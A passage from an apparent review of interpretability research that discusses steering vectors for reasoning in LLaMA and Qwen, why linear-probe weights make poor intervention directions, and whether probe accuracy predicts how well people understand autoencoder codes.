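The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the correct answers to identify which vectors recovered them. Six of the tasks have only two possible answers and sixteen are multiple choice, so with about 200 vectors per question, some will lead to the right answer by luck. Luck is a poor explanation for the result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers. LLaMA answered only 9% of these correctly without reasoning, but did about as well with the vectors as with written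 reasoning, at 85%. Still, a vector averaged over all the questions in a task gave no improvement on average, so the method can't yet help with questions whose answers aren't already known.

They didn't use the probes' weights as directions because a linear probe may give weight to a coordinate only to cancel noise. The weight vector differed greatly in direction from the difference between the class averages, with a median cosine similarity of 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen. An accurate probe therefore doesn't necessarily give a good direction for an intervention.

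### Whether people can understand the code

An intervention can show that a network uses a coordinate without showing that anyone understands it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) tests understanding by having people adjust the dimensions of a code until the model's output matches a target. They can learn what a dimension means only from visible changes in the output, so a dimension that the decoder doesn't use doesn't help them.

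The researchers first checked that the task could detect differences between models whose interpretability was already known. Better performance on the task also correlated with better subjective understanding, which they measured in several independent ways. They then compared many disentanglement methods from the literature. Methods that improve disentanglement on synthetic data also made models easier to understand on real data, and the researchers knew of no earlier evidence for this.

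There are good reasons to doubt that linear-probe accuracy would predict success at this task. A linear probe does equally well whether each coordinate controls one visible factor or a linear mixture of them all, as with Eastwood and colleagues' mixed labels. But with the mixed code, a participant who wants to change only the brightness has to move every coordinate by the right amount. Conversely, in Seybold and colleagues' plots of two-dimensional codes, a person can see clusters of digits that a linear probe separates poorly.

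The studies discussed so far do not show that linear-probe accuracy predicts how well people understand a code. Alain and Bengio, Hewitt and Liang, and Seybold and colleagues all measured linear-probe accuracy, but none tested understanding with human participants. A direct test would measure linear-probe accuracy and human performance for a set of autoencoders with codes of the same size, and check whether the two measures rank the autoencoders in the same order. It should also include an MLP probe, to test whether linear separability predicts human performance any better than label information does.
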